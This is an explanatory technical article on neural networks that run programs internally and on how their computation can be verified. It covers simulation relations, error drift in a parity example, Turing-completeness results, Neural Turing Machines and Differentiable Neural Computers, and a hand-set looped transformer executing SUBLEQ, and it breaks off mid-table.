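# Neural networks that run programs internally, and whether their computation can be verified

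## What it means for a network to run a program, and what it would take to check it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters. In the usual description, it maps an input to an output in one pass, such as a photograph to a label. Some networks work more like an ordinary computer. They carry out a procedure step by step and keep intermediate results in a table of memory cells, in their own internal numbers, or in text they write for themselves. Research on such networks runs from theoretical constructions of the early 1990s to today's language models.

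An engineer can check an ordinary program by reading its source code, pausing it at any line and inspecting the variables. A network that appears to perform the same procedure consists of thousands or billions of mostly unlabeled numbers. It may follow the procedure exactly, follow it for a while and then deviate, or reach the right answers by a different method. To tell these cases apart, we need to define precisely what it means for a network to run a program and what would count as checking it.

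### Weights, activations and steps

A network's weights are the parameters that stay fixed while it runs, and its activations are the numbers it computes from a particular input. The simplest layer takes a list of numbers (a vector), multiplies it by a table of weights (a matrix), adds a constant to each result and passes each sum through a nonlinear function. The most common nonlinear function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

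Language models use a more elaborate unit, the transformer layer, which works on a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) describes the arithmetic. The layer multiplies the vector at each position by three weight matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. The inner product of one position's query with an earlier position's key gives a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive fractions that add up to one. The layer averages the values using these fractions as weights, multiplies the result by another matrix, and adds it to the vector at that position. This operation, called attention, moves information between positions. A small ReLU network then processes each position separately, and the layer adds its output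 to the vector at that position. A model stacks many such layers, uses the last vector to choose the next token, appends that token to the sequence and starts again.

A recurrent step uses the same weights again and again. In a slightly simplified version of the formula that Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, use, the network holds a vector h and replaces it at each step by

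h′ = φ(A·h + b)

where A is a matrix and b a vector, both of which may depend on the current input, and φ is a nonlinear function or nothing at all. A looped transformer follows the same pattern, with a block of transformer layers in place of the formula. For running programs the repetition matters a good deal. A stack of 40 layers performs 40 steps and stops, whereas a loop can continue for as long as the procedure requires.

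### Where a program's state can live

A program is a finite list of instructions. Each instruction changes a few stored values and determines which instruction comes next. The machine state is everything the program needs to continue from a given step: the contents of memory, the variables and the position in the program. A second machine with the same program could finish the run from a copy of that state.

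Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes CompCert, a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine code) with a machine-checked proof of correctness. In one of CompCert's internal languages, a machine state consists of the code of the current function, the position in that code, the register values, the memory contents and the function calls still waiting to finish. The execution trace is the sequence of these states over a run, or of the changes between them.

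A network that runs a program can store the machine's state in the text it writes. Brösamle and Eckstein construct transformers that imitate a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. A Turing machine has an endless tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. For each step of the machine, the transformer writes a token that records the machine's new internal state, the symbol it wrote and the direction its head moved, so a reader can follow the computation in the text. A trained language model's text is a less complete record, because it may omit information that the model's activations carry.

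Other networks read and write an external memory, a table of vectors separate from the weights, and locate entries by address or by content. The Neural Turing Machine of 2014 is the best-known early example. A checker can see which vector changed at which step, even if its meaning remains unclear.

The machine state may instead be held in a latent state, a vector of real numbers whose meaning nobody assigned in advance. *Neural Computers* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a network in which one such vector takes over the whole role of a running computer. At each step the network computes a new vector from the old one, the current screen image and the user's action, and then generates the next screen image from the new vector. To learn the value of a variable in the imitated computer, a checker would first have to find out whether and how the vector encodes it.

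A vector of numbers can be interpretable. In *Loom* (Turkcan, 2026), a looped transformer holds its entire machine state in one matrix, and the designer chose the purpose of every row. How interpretable a network's state is therefore depends largely on how its weights were produced.

A designer can set a network's weights by hand, or a compiler can compute them from a program. In both cases someone knows the intended encoding before the network first runs. Training instead adjusts the weights until the network produces the right outputs on a set of examples, and the encoding is whatever results. Developers can narrow the possible encodings by training on execution traces, which show every intermediate step and are called "hints" in the field. *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) uses such traces, on graphs of at most 16 nodes, to train networks on classic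 graph algorithms such as breadth-first search.

Training on final answers alone gives the least control over how a network computes, because any method that produces the right output scores equally well. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision* (2023) cites a case in which networks with almost perfect test scores relied on accidental similarities between training and test data instead of executing the algorithm. Researchers discovered this when they generated the test data differently. The training of Zhuge and colleagues' networks gives almost as little control, since they learn from recordings of screens and user actions, without access to the recorded computer's memory.

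### Tests and proofs

Checking a network requires first stating what it should do. A specification gives the required output for every input in a domain, the set of inputs it covers. For example, "for every pair of integers from 0 to 255, output their sum" is a specification with a domain of 65,536 pairs, while "adds two numbers" is too vague to check. A test runs the network on some inputs from the domain and compares the outputs with the specification. A proof shows that the network meets the specification on every input in the domain. Leroy uses the term "certificate" for a proof that the user of some code can check without trusting whoever produced the code.

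Testing a network on every possible input proves whether it computes a function correctly, provided that it does the same arithmetic in use as in the test. For two 8-bit integers, this takes 65,536 tests. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) certify several small networks this way for standard 32-bit arithmetic. Exhaustive testing is infeasible for two 64-bit integers, because there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ pairs and a machine testing a billion per second would need about 10²² years. Testing only some of the pairs would not show whether the network is correct on the rest.

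Proofs also rest on things that are not proved. Leroy lists what a user of CompCert still has to trust: the formal definitions of the source and target languages, the components the proof doesn't cover (including the assembler and linker), the tools that made the compiler executable, and the software that checked the proof. Leroy considers the definitions perhaps the most delicate. Experts can review and test them, which gives reasonable confidence but no formal guarantee that they match what programmers mean. A network's specification has the same problem, since a network can provably meet a specification that is wrong.

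### The simulation relation

A program may run for a million steps or forever, so no set of test runs can cover all its behaviour. The main tool for handling this is the simulation relation, which goes back at least to Milner (1971). In *An Algebraic Definition of Simulation Between Programs*, Milner defined such a relation between ordinary programs and gave a technique for proving that it holds. Lynch and Vaandrager (1994), in *Forward and Backward Simulations*, describe its simplest form, the refinement. A refinement maps each state of an implementation to a state of a specification, so that start states map to start states and each step of the implementation corresponds to a step, or a short sequence of steps, of the specification.

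N is one step of the network, P is one step of the program, and D is a decoding function that translates a network state h into a machine state. The relation requires two things.

1. At the start, D(h) is the initial machine state of the program.
2. For every network state h that can occur, D(N(h)) = P(D(h)).

The second line means that letting the network take a step and then decoding gives the same result as decoding first and then letting the program take a step.

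These two conditions, which concern only the starting state and a single step, are enough to prove the network correct over any number of steps. The proof is by induction. By the first condition, the decoded network state equals the program's state at step 0. If the two are equal after t steps, they are also equal after t + 1 steps, because by the second condition one more network step followed by decoding gives the same result as one more program step.

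Much of the difficulty is in covering "every network state that can occur." In practice the prover chooses a set of network states, shows that it contains the starting state and that no step leads out of it, and then proves that the second condition holds throughout the set.

Choosing the relation can be the hard part of the proof. When CompCert assigns a program's variables to the processor's limited registers, the relation that works requires a variable to keep its value in its new location only if the rest of the run still needs that value. Leroy points out that the more obvious relation, which requires this of every variable, is too strict, because two variables may share a register if the program never needs both at once. Once Leroy had found the right relation, the rest of the proof was routine.

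The decoding function also needs to be checked. Suppose a network merely stores its inputs in a list, and a decoder runs the whole program on that list. Both conditions hold, even though the decoder does all the program's computation. A simulation relation is therefore informative about the network only if the decoder is simple, such as one that reads off the sign of a number, and whoever checks the network knows exactly what the decoder is.

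Proofs of this type exist for networks. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) construct a ReLU network for any given Turing machine. The network is only four neurons wide and reproduces the machine exactly when it runs in a loop. Each step of the machine corresponds to a fixed number of network steps, and the network and the machine agree at all times.

### A worked example: one bit of parity

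Parity is about the smallest program with a state worth following. It reads a stream of zeros and ones and tracks whether the number of ones so far is even or odd. Suppose a network stores this bit as a single number h, which is +1 for even and −1 for odd. The network multiplies h by −1 when the input is 1 and leaves it unchanged when the input is 0. The decoder takes the sign of h. With exact arithmetic, both conditions hold and the network is correct for streams of any length.

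Now suppose each step also adds an error of up to 0.1, because of rounding or because the trained weights are only approximately right. Multiplying by +1 or −1 does not change the size of an existing error, so the errors can add up, and after t steps h may be as far as 0.1 × t from its correct value. The sign is guaranteed to be correct through step 9, but h may be zero at step 10 and have the wrong sign at step 11. The table shows the worst case, in which every input is 1 and every error pushes h towards the wrong sign.

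| Step | Correct value | h without snapping | h with snapping, just before the snap | h with snapping, after the snap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −1 |
| 2 | +1 | +0.8 | +0.9 | +1 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.7 | −0.9 | −1 |
| 9 | −1 | −0.1 | −0.9 | −1 |
| 10 | +1 | 0.0 | +0.9 | +1 |
| 11 | −1 | +0.1 | −0.9 | −1 |

The induction fails because the second condition no longer holds for every state that can occur. For example, when h = +0.05, an input of 0 should preserve the bit, but an error of −0.1 changes h to −0.05 and flips the bit.

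A test could easily miss the fault. If the errors are random and evenly spread between −0.1 and +0.1, they partly cancel out, and the network gives the wrong bit in only about 0.7% of runs after 50 steps, rising to about 29% after 1,000 steps.

Snapping h back to +1 or −1 after every step keeps the error from building up. A ReLU network can do this by doubling h and cutting the result off at +1 and −1, so that any value of at least 0.5 becomes exactly +1 and any value of at most −0.5 becomes exactly −1. The induction then works again, because if h is exactly +1 or −1 before a step, it is within 0.1 of the correct value after the step, and the snap restores that value exactly. The last layer of Turkcan's transformer does the same for its memory and program counter, snapping values within 0.1 of +1 or −1 back to those values.

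The guarantee depends on the error bound of 0.1, which has to be proved for both values of h and both inputs, since the largest error in a sample of runs may not be the largest possible. If an error does carry h across the threshold, the snap produces a clean but wrong bit, which leaves no sign of the error in the state.

Trained networks show the same kind of drift. Chung and colleagues studied recurrent networks whose step is affine, meaning it uses the earlier formula without the nonlinear function φ. They prove that if such a network exactly preserves its coded states over inputs that should not change them, it also preserves any error in a direction that separates those states. They estimate the number of steps until the codes become unreadable as half the distance between the codes divided by the average drift per step. For the parity example, with codes 2 apart and a drift of 0.1 per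 step, this gives ten steps.

They then trained 13 kinds of network on sequences of up to 60 inputs and tested them on up to 1,000, with 90% accuracy as the pass mark. Both nonlinear networks passed at length 1,000 on parity and on two harder tasks. Results for the affine networks varied widely. With one layer, Mamba-3 passed parity only up to length 200 and its predecessor, Mamba, did not learn the task, but several others passed at 1,000. An affine step therefore rules out correction, but a network that uses one can still perform adequately on long sequences. A nonlinear step makes correction possible but does not guarantee it. These tests do not show whether any of the 13 networks would remain accurate at length 10,000.

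Rodionov and Prokhorenkova designed a network architecture that forces the features of each node and edge in a graph into one of a finite set of allowed states after every step. The learned steps then form a finite table, which let them prove the learned algorithms correct for any test data.

### What Turing completeness does and does not settle

Theoretical papers often describe a type of network as Turing complete, meaning that for every function a Turing machine can compute, some network of that type computes it. Since a Turing machine has an unlimited tape, a network that matches it must have unlimited storage somewhere.

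The precision of a single number can provide that room. Using Siegelmann and Sontag's 1991 method, Bournez and colleagues write the tape as a fraction in base 4, with the digit 1 for a zero and the digit 3 for a one. The tape 0, 1, 1 becomes 1/4 + 3/16 + 3/64 = 0.484375. Every tape that begins with a zero gives a number below 0.5, and every tape that begins with a one gives a number of at least 0.75. This gap lets a ReLU network read the first cell. But each cell takes two binary digits, and a 32-bit floating-point number has only 24, enough for 12 cells. Snapping doesn't help, because the numbers for neighbouring tapes get closer together as the tape grows. The exactness theorem of Bournez and colleagues therefore requires an exact encoding at the start and does not guarantee correct results for inputs that are only close to an exact encoding.

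Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019), in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, assume numbers of arbitrary precision in their proof for transformers. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) keeps the precision fixed and instead lets the context window, the stretch of text that the model can take in at once, grow with the memory the task needs. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object that a model with a longer window is a different model, so such results describe a family of ever larger transformers and reveal little about any one system in use. What a fixed model with fixed precision can compute depends on how the system handles text that no longer fits in the window. If it condenses old text into a summary, it can do no more than a machine with a finite number of states, and so cannot tell whether two strings of unlimited length are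 identical. If it can read and write an outside memory without limit, it is Turing complete. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, similarly conclude that a single transformer of finite precision cannot do arithmetic on expressions of unlimited length, while an agent that combines such transformers with a memory and simple tools can reproduce any Turing machine.

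Finite precision need not be a limit in practice. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that their text-writing construction tolerates rounding to a common 16-bit number format in contexts of up to around 10³⁸ tokens, whereas the same rounding can break earlier constructions at short lengths. They also stress that their theorems concern what a network can do with some choice of weights. Such results do not in general imply that training will find those weights.

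No algorithm can decide, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever halt. So if a class of networks can imitate every Turing machine, no algorithm can decide, for every network in the class, whether it will ever produce a given output. Bournez and colleagues prove this even for networks four neurons wide that run in a loop with no limit on the number of steps. The result rules out a universal checker, but it may still be possible to prove what a particular network does, and a designer who supplies a simulation relation along with the weights has provided the core of such a proof.

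The obstacle to checking a real, finite machine is the number of states it can be in. A deterministic machine with n bits of state and no further input has 2ⁿ possible states. Once a state recurs, the run repeats forever, so a checker only has to follow the run until it halts or repeats. With 32 bits there are about 4.3 billion states, which a laptop can work through. A latent state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has 65,536 bits and roughly 10¹⁹⁷²⁸ possible states, which is too many to enumerate. A checker then has to rely on structure, such as a decoder that maps these states onto the few states of a small program.

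### Proof of execution and proof of correctness

Some cryptographic work also uses the word "proof", but with a different aim. Customers who use a language model over the internet cannot see what runs on the provider's machines. *NanoZK* (2026) warns that the provider may secretly substitute a cheaper model or return an output that the advertised computation did not produce. Cryptographic proofs of inference address both risks. The provider publishes a commitment, a short piece of data that binds the provider to specific weights without revealing them, and attaches to each answer a proof that those weights produce it from the given input.

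Such a scheme must be complete and sound. Completeness means that an honest provider can always produce a proof that the customer's software accepts. Soundness means that a dishonest provider cannot, except with negligible probability. If the scheme is also zero-knowledge, the customer learns nothing further about the weights. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies the idea to auditing training and defines a similar guarantee, in which an accepted proof convinces the auditor that a claimed value is the result of applying a stated function to the outputs of the committed weights.

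A cryptographic proof that a provider ran certain weights does not show that those weights compute the right function. For example, the parity network without snapping may return the wrong bit at step 11, and a proof of that run would still pass every check, because the weights do produce that bit. A proof of correctness shows that a particular set of weights meets the specification, but not that the provider used them. With both proofs, a customer can conclude that the answer received meets the specification, provided that both proofs refer to the same weights and the same arithmetic.

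## Neural Turing Machines and Differentiable Neural Computers: learning to use an external memory

A conventional computer has a separate processor and memory, so a user can add memory without changing the processor. Recurrent networks of the early 2010s had no such separation. The standard type, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), used its internal state as its memory, and the number of weights grew with the square of that state's size. In *Neural Turing Machines*, Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014) connected a network to a separate memory and trained the whole system on examples of inputs and correct outputs. Two years later, a larger team at the same London laboratory, Google DeepMind, extended the design and named it the Differentiable Neural Computer (DNC).

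### Soft addressing

A Neural Turing Machine has two parts, a memory and a controller. The memory is a matrix M with N rows, and M(i) is the vector in row i. The controller is an ordinary network, either an LSTM or a feedforward network with no state of its own. At each step the controller receives the current input and the vector it last read from memory. It produces an output and the numbers that control the next read and write.

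A conventional computer reads exactly one address at a time, which is hard to learn by gradient descent, the usual training method. Gradient descent computes how a tiny change in each weight would change the error, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. A tiny change in the weights usually leaves a choice such as "row 7" exactly as it was, so the method gets no guidance. With soft addressing, every read and write instead involves all the rows to different degrees. These degrees form a weighting w, a list of N fractions that add up to one. A read returns the weighted average of the rows:

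r = w(1)·M(1) + w(2)·M(2) + … + w(N)·M(N)

For a write, the controller produces an erase vector e, with entries between 0 and 1, and an add vector a. Each row then becomes

M′(i) = M(i) ∘ (1 − w(i)·e) + w(i)·a

where ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. If w(i) is 1 and every entry of e is 1, the vector a replaces the old row. If w(i) is 0, the row stays as it was.

Four operations produce the weighting.

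1. Content lookup compares a key vector k from the controller with every row. The measure is cosine similarity, K(k, M(i)) = k·M(i) / (|k|·|M(i)|), which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. A softmax turns the similarities into weights, w_c(i) = exp(β·K(k, M(i))) / Σ_j exp(β·K(k, M(j))). The larger the key strength β, the more the best match dominates.
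2. A gate g between 0 and 1 mixes in the weighting from the previous step: w_g = g·w_c + (1 − g)·w_prev.
3. A shift moves the weighting along the rows. The controller assigns a weight s to each allowed move, such as −1, 0 and +1, and w_s(i) = Σ_j w_g(j)·s(i − j), wrapping around at the ends of the memory.
4. Sharpening raises each weight to a power γ of at least 1 and rescales the results to add up to one: w(i) = w_s(i)^γ / Σ_j w_s(j)^γ.

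The network moves through the memory one row at a time when the gate is 0 and the shift is +1, as a program steps through an array. When the gate is 1, it can jump to any row whose content it can approximate.

### One read, worked through

Suppose the memory has four rows, the key is (1, 0), the gate is 1 and there is no shift.

| Row | Contents | Similarity to key | Weight, β = 1 | Weight, β = 10 | Weight, β = 10 and γ = 3 |
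|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.431 | 0.881 | 0.998 |
| 2 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.353 | 0.119 | 0.002 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 0.0 | 0.158 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 4 | (−1, 0) | −1.0 | 0.058 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Vector read | | | (0.65, 0.37) | (0.98, 0.07) | (1.00, 0.00) |

At β = 1 the read returns a blend that matches none of the rows, but at β = 10 it returns something close to row 1. Sharpening makes the read almost discrete.

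Sharpening matters most when the weighting moves. Suppose a shift puts 0.8 on the intended move and 0.1 on the move to either side, as in an example from Graves and colleagues. After ten such shifts without sharpening, only about 29% of the weight is still on the correct row. Sharpening with γ = 3 after every shift keeps more than 99% there. The parity network had the same kind of drift, and sharpening corrects it much as snapping did. The correction is only approximate because the other rows always keep a small share of the weight.

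### Copying, recalling and sorting

In the copy task, the network received a sequence of random eight-bit vectors and then had to reproduce it from memory. Graves and colleagues trained it on sequences of 1 to 20 vectors, with a memory of 128 rows. It then copied sequences of 30 and 50 vectors with very few mistakes, whereas an LSTM's accuracy fell rapidly beyond 20. At length 120, the network made a few small errors and one large one, outputting one vector twice so that every later vector came one place late.

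Plots of the weightings showed almost all the weight on one row at a time. The focus moved one row per input, and during output it followed the same rows in the same order. The researchers inferred a short program from these plots: write each input to the current row and move to the next, return to the start, then read row by row. This program describes the network's behaviour well but not exactly, since the network could output a vector twice, which the program would never do.

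In a variant of the task, the network had to repeat the sequence a given number of times and then emit an end marker. After training with up to ten repetitions, it could keep repeating the sequence past ten but lost count, emitting the end marker after every repetition beyond the eleventh.

In the associative recall task, the network saw a list of items, then one of them again, and had to output the item that came next in the list. After training on lists of up to six items, the version with a feedforward controller was nearly perfect on lists of 12. The researchers worked out the method used by a version with an LSTM controller from plots of its memory. At the end of each item, the network wrote a summary of that item to memory. When the query arrived, it recomputed the summary, found the matching row by content and shifted by one row to reach the next item.

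For sorting, the input was 20 vectors, each with a priority between −1 and 1, and the correct output was the 16 vectors with the highest priorities, in order. The Neural Turing Machine clearly outperformed the LSTM, but the researchers reported results only for lists of this size, so the experiment does not show whether the network could sort longer ones. In the plots, the network seemed to choose the memory row for each vector by a roughly linear function of its priority, and then to read the rows in order. This method might fail on longer lists, because more vectors would have similar priorities and be assigned to the same rows.

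### The Differentiable Neural Computer

In *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* (2016), Graves, Wayne and colleagues listed three faults in the Neural Turing Machine's memory. Blocks of data could overwrite one another, the network could not free rows for reuse, and it lost the order of the entries whenever the write position jumped. The DNC kept content lookup but replaced the shifts with two new mechanisms.

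Usage-based allocation finds free rows. Each row has a usage value between 0 and 1, which rises when the network writes to the row and which the controller can lower after a read. The system sorts the rows from least to most used, then gives each row an allocation weight of one minus its usage, multiplied by the usages of all the rows before it. If rows 1, 2 and 3 have usages of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, row 2 gets a weight of 0.9, row 3 gets 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and row 1 gets 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005. A write to new space would then go almost entirely to row 2, the least used row.

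Temporal links record the order of writing in an N × N matrix L, in which L(i, j) is close to 1 if the network wrote to row i directly after row j. If p is a weighting that marks the last row written, a write with weighting w changes each link between two different rows to

L′(i, j) = (1 − w(i) − w(j))·L(i, j) + w(i)·p(j)

The first term removes old links to and from the row being written, and the second adds a link from the row written before it. Multiplying a read weighting by L moves the focus to the row written next, and multiplying by the transpose of L moves it to the row written previously. The controller chooses a mixture of forward movement, backward movement and content lookup for each read.

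The researchers trained DNCs on random graphs. The network received each graph as an unordered list of connections, followed by a question, and the problems became harder in stages. The researchers then tested the networks, without further training, on a map of central London Underground stations with 84 connections. Given a starting station and a sequence of seven lines to follow, the network named the whole route correctly in 98.8% of cases. It found a shortest route of four steps in only 55.3% of cases, even though the researchers restricted its choices to connections that left the current station. On an invented family tree, it correctly answered 81.8% of questions about four-step relations such as "maternal great uncle". The best LSTM they found never got past the first stage of training on the easiest task, following a given route, and its accuracy there averaged 37%.

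The block puzzle, called Mini-SHRDLU after an AI program of the early 1970s, used a 3 × 3 board with up to six numbered blocks. The network first received up to ten goals, each a lettered list of constraints such as "block 6 below block 2". It then received one letter and had to move the blocks to satisfy that goal. It learned from rewards for satisfied constraints, without seeing correct solutions. The researchers trained 20 DNCs and 20 LSTMs, and only DNCs completed the full sequence of increasingly hard lessons.

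### Why the designs stayed small

These experiments used at most 512 memory rows. Graves and colleagues expected real-world data to need thousands or millions, but soft addressing over a large memory takes a lot of computation. A straightforward implementation also keeps a copy of the entire memory for every step to compute gradients. In *Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes*, Rae, Hunt and colleagues (2016) measured the memory and time used by a Neural Turing Machine trained on sequences of 100 steps. It used about 30 MiB with 64 rows and 29 GiB with 64,000. With a million rows, one forward and backward pass took 12 seconds. The DNC's link matrix grows even faster. For a million rows it has a trillion entries, which take up about 4 terabytes at 32 bits each. However, the DNC's designers found that keeping only a few links per row worked about as well.

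Rae and colleagues proposed Sparse Access Memory, which reads only the few rows with the highest weights, typically four or eight. An index finds these rows without comparing the key with every row. The system stores only the changes made at each step and undoes them when it computes the gradients. This reduced memory use from 29 GiB to 7.8 MiB and running time from 12 seconds to 7 milliseconds. The sparse network learned to copy about as well as the dense ones and learned associative recall and sorting faster. After training on associative recall with sequences of up to 10,000 steps, it still worked at 200,000. Since this method appeared in the same year as the DNC, memory use and running time alone cannot explain why the designs stayed small.

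Training was also unreliable. Aleš (2016), in *Neural Turing Machines*, attributed the difficulty to the long chain of steps that gradients must pass through. Collier and Beel (2018), in *Implementing Neural Turing Machines*, examined seven open-source versions that others had written because the original authors had not released their code. Three of them sometimes failed in training because the gradients became undefined. Success depended heavily on the memory's initial contents. When every entry started at 0.000001, the network learned to copy about 3.5 times as fast as when it had to learn the initial values. With random initial values, which five of the seven versions used, it did not learn the task in the time allowed.

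The DNC's results varied widely from run to run. On bAbI, a set of 20 types of simple questions about short stories, the best of 20 networks had an error rate of 3.8%, about half the previous best of 7.5%. *Improving Differentiable Neural Computers Through Memory Masking, De-allocation, and Link Distribution Sharpness* (Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2019) gives the DNC's average over all 20 networks as 16.7%.

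Csordás and Schmidhuber also found that the DNC failed when it had to store and repeat many sequences in a row. They traced its problems to three faults in the memory.

- Content lookup compares the key with the whole row, including the part the network is trying to retrieve. Suppose the first entry of each row is a tag and the second is data. For the key (1, 0), the correctly tagged row (1, 3) has a similarity of only 0.32, while the weakly tagged row (0.2, 0.1) has 0.89.
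- Freeing a row lowers its usage value but leaves its contents in place, so later lookups can still find outdated data.
- Small errors in the write weightings build up in the link matrix, and following several links in a row blurs the focus exponentially.

Their remedies were to mask the irrelevant part of the key and the rows, to erase freed rows and to sharpen the links. With all three, the network solved the long repetition task perfectly. Masking and erasing without sharpening reduced the average bAbI error to 9.5%, while sharpening slightly worsened it.

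Another limitation was that researchers had mostly tested the Neural Turing Machine on small, carefully designed problems, as *Dynamic Neural Turing Machine* (2016) observes. Memory networks, a rival design that could read its memory but not modify it, were easier to train and were used more often for realistic tasks.

### Neural Programmer-Interpreters: training on the steps

A Neural Turing Machine learns its procedure from inputs and outputs alone. Reed and de Freitas (2015), in *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, instead trained a network on execution traces. Its core, an LSTM, works with an ordinary scratch pad, such as an array of digits with movable pointers. At each step, the core receives a vector that identifies the current program, the program's arguments and the values at the pointers. It then outputs which subprogram to call next, with which arguments, and whether to return to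 the caller. A call stack saves the caller's state until the subprogram returns. To add two numbers, for example, the program ADD calls ADD1 to add one column and then LSHIFT to move the pointers left.

Training on traces greatly reduced the number of examples needed. After training on eight traces, the network sorted 20-number arrays almost perfectly by bubble sort, which repeatedly sweeps through an array and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. After training on 1,216 traces of arrays with 2 to 20 numbers, it could sort arrays of up to about 60 numbers, but on longer ones its sweeps took the wrong number of steps. When trained to add numbers of up to 20 digits, it added correctly at every length tested, up to 3,000 digits.

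Cai, Shin and Song (2017) turned such tests into proofs in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*. In the original addition traces, ADD runs in a loop and its LSTM state carries over from column to column, so longer numbers can lead to states that never occurred in any test. In the new traces, ADD processes one column and then calls itself. Every call starts with the LSTM state reset to zero and lasts a limited number of steps, so only finitely many situations can arise within a call. If the network handles all of them correctly, induction shows that it is correct for inputs of any length.

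For addition, 20,181 problems covered every case, assuming that both numbers have the same number of digits and no leading zeros. For topological sorting, which orders the nodes of a graph so that every arrow points forward, 73 graphs were enough. For quicksort, one array of ten numbers was enough, because the network receives the answers to a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether one number is larger than another, instead of the numbers themselves. The trained networks passed all these checks. Recursion also improved results in ordinary tests. After training on four traces of five-number arrays, the non-recursive quicksort network correctly sorted 20% of arrays of length 22 and 3% of length 30, while the recursive one sorted every test array, up to length 70.

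The proofs depend on a correct list of possible situations, which the researchers derived partly by hand, and on the conventional code that runs the scratch pad and the stack. To make the proofs possible, Cai and colleagues changed what the bubble sort network could observe. They also rewrote an earlier version of quicksort that had worked just as well in tests, because its cases were too hard to list. They acknowledge that the method does not extend to inputs such as images or speech, where the number of cases may be infinite. More basically, whoever supplies the traces must already have a working program. *Reservoir Memory Machines as Neural Computers* (2020) has the same limit. It makes every memory access discrete and turns learning to address the memory into simple classification, but only if the training data show the correct accesses.

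### External memory by 2026

By 2026, transformers routinely used the central idea of reading a memory by content. Silva (2026), in *A Symbolic Neural CPU for Quantization-Simulated Writeback and Interpretable Program Execution*, notes that researchers now interpret attention as a restricted form of the DNC's memory access. The keys and values form a memory that the model writes only once and that several attention heads read in parallel. Attention also keeps keys and values separate, which avoids the first of the faults that Csordás and Schmidhuber found.

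Standard attention also involves every stored entry, so, like a soft read, it takes more computation as the number of entries grows. Its advantage is that training can process all positions of a text at once, because a transformer never changes an entry after writing it. A Neural Turing Machine has to go step by step, since each write may depend on what the previous step read.

Rewritable memory is still used mainly outside the network, in the memory banks of agents built on language models. Some research on learned program execution also continues, including Silva's own system, in which every operation and register can be inspected.

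### What a checker can read

The addresses are the easiest part of a Neural Turing Machine to check. In one of the 2014 experiments, the network predicted the next bit of a random sequence, apparently by counting in memory which bits had followed each five-bit pattern. Graves and colleagues used plots of its memory use to investigate a wrong prediction, and found that the network had probably looked up the row for 01111 instead of the row for 01101. This diagnosis works only if the weighting is concentrated on one row, because a read that blends several rows has no single address.

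A checker has to learn the encoding to read the memory's contents. For the Underground task, Graves and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 40,000 vectors that the DNC had written, each paired with the connection the DNC had just received. The classifier could recover the connection stored in each row. This method works when the experimenter already knows what the memory should contain, but it would not reveal information that nobody thought to look for.

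A similar classifier for the block puzzle predicted the network's first move from the memory contents just after the goal was written, up to about 60 steps before the move. It was right 89% of the time, against 17% for a guess based on how often each move occurred. The researchers concluded that the network had made a plan. The result shows that the memory held information about the coming move, but not that the controller used it to choose the move. To establish that, they would have had to alter the stored vectors and see whether the move changed.

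Csordás and Schmidhuber suspected that the DNC solved short repetition tasks by using a different lookup key for each repetition, which would explain why it failed on long ones. They could not confirm this, because neither the keys nor the stored vectors were easy to interpret.

The controller is even harder to read. An LSTM controller can keep the position in the program, a counter or a copy of earlier data in its own latent state, which the memory plots do not show. A feedforward controller keeps no state of its own between steps, so the complete machine state consists of the memory, the latest weightings and the vectors last read. A checker can record all of these but would still not know what the stored vectors mean.

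To prove that the actual network correctly runs the inferred copy program, one would need a decoder for the stored vectors and a bound, valid for every possible input, on the drift from each soft read and write. Graves and colleagues provided neither in their 2014 or 2016 papers. Cai and colleagues observed in 2017 that earlier work on neural programs had not aimed for provable guarantees on longer inputs.

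## A looped transformer with hand-set weights that executes instructions

The memory of a Neural Turing Machine is hard to read because training determines the encoding. In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) instead designed a transformer and set all its weights by hand. Its input is a table of numbers that contains both a program and the program's data. Each pass through the transformer's ten layers executes one instruction and produces an updated table, which becomes the next input. The weights are the same for every program, so the user runs a different program by changing the table.

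### A computer with one instruction

The machine has only one instruction, SUBLEQ(a, b, c), short for "subtract and branch if less than or equal to zero".

1. Subtract the number in cell a from the number in cell b, and store the result in b.
2. If the result is zero or negative, continue with instruction c. Otherwise continue with the next instruction in the list.

Mavaddat and Parhami showed in 1988 that a computer with one instruction of this type can run any program, given unlimited memory. Giannou and colleagues use a slightly restricted version, in which a program cannot overwrite its own instructions, and prove that it is still universal. Their proof translates programs for the Minsky machine, a simple universal computer that can only add one to a register, or test it for zero and subtract one.

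SUBLEQ has no addition, but subtracting a negative number has the same effect. Suppose cell X holds 3, cell Y holds 5 and cell Z holds 0. Three instructions add X to Y:

| Instruction | Subtraction | X | Y | Z | Continue with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: SUBLEQ(X, Z, 2) | 0 − 3 = −3 | 3 | 5 | −3 | 2, by the branch |
| 2: SUBLEQ(Z, Y, 3) | 5 − (−3) = 8 | 3 | 8 | −3 | 3, as next in the list |
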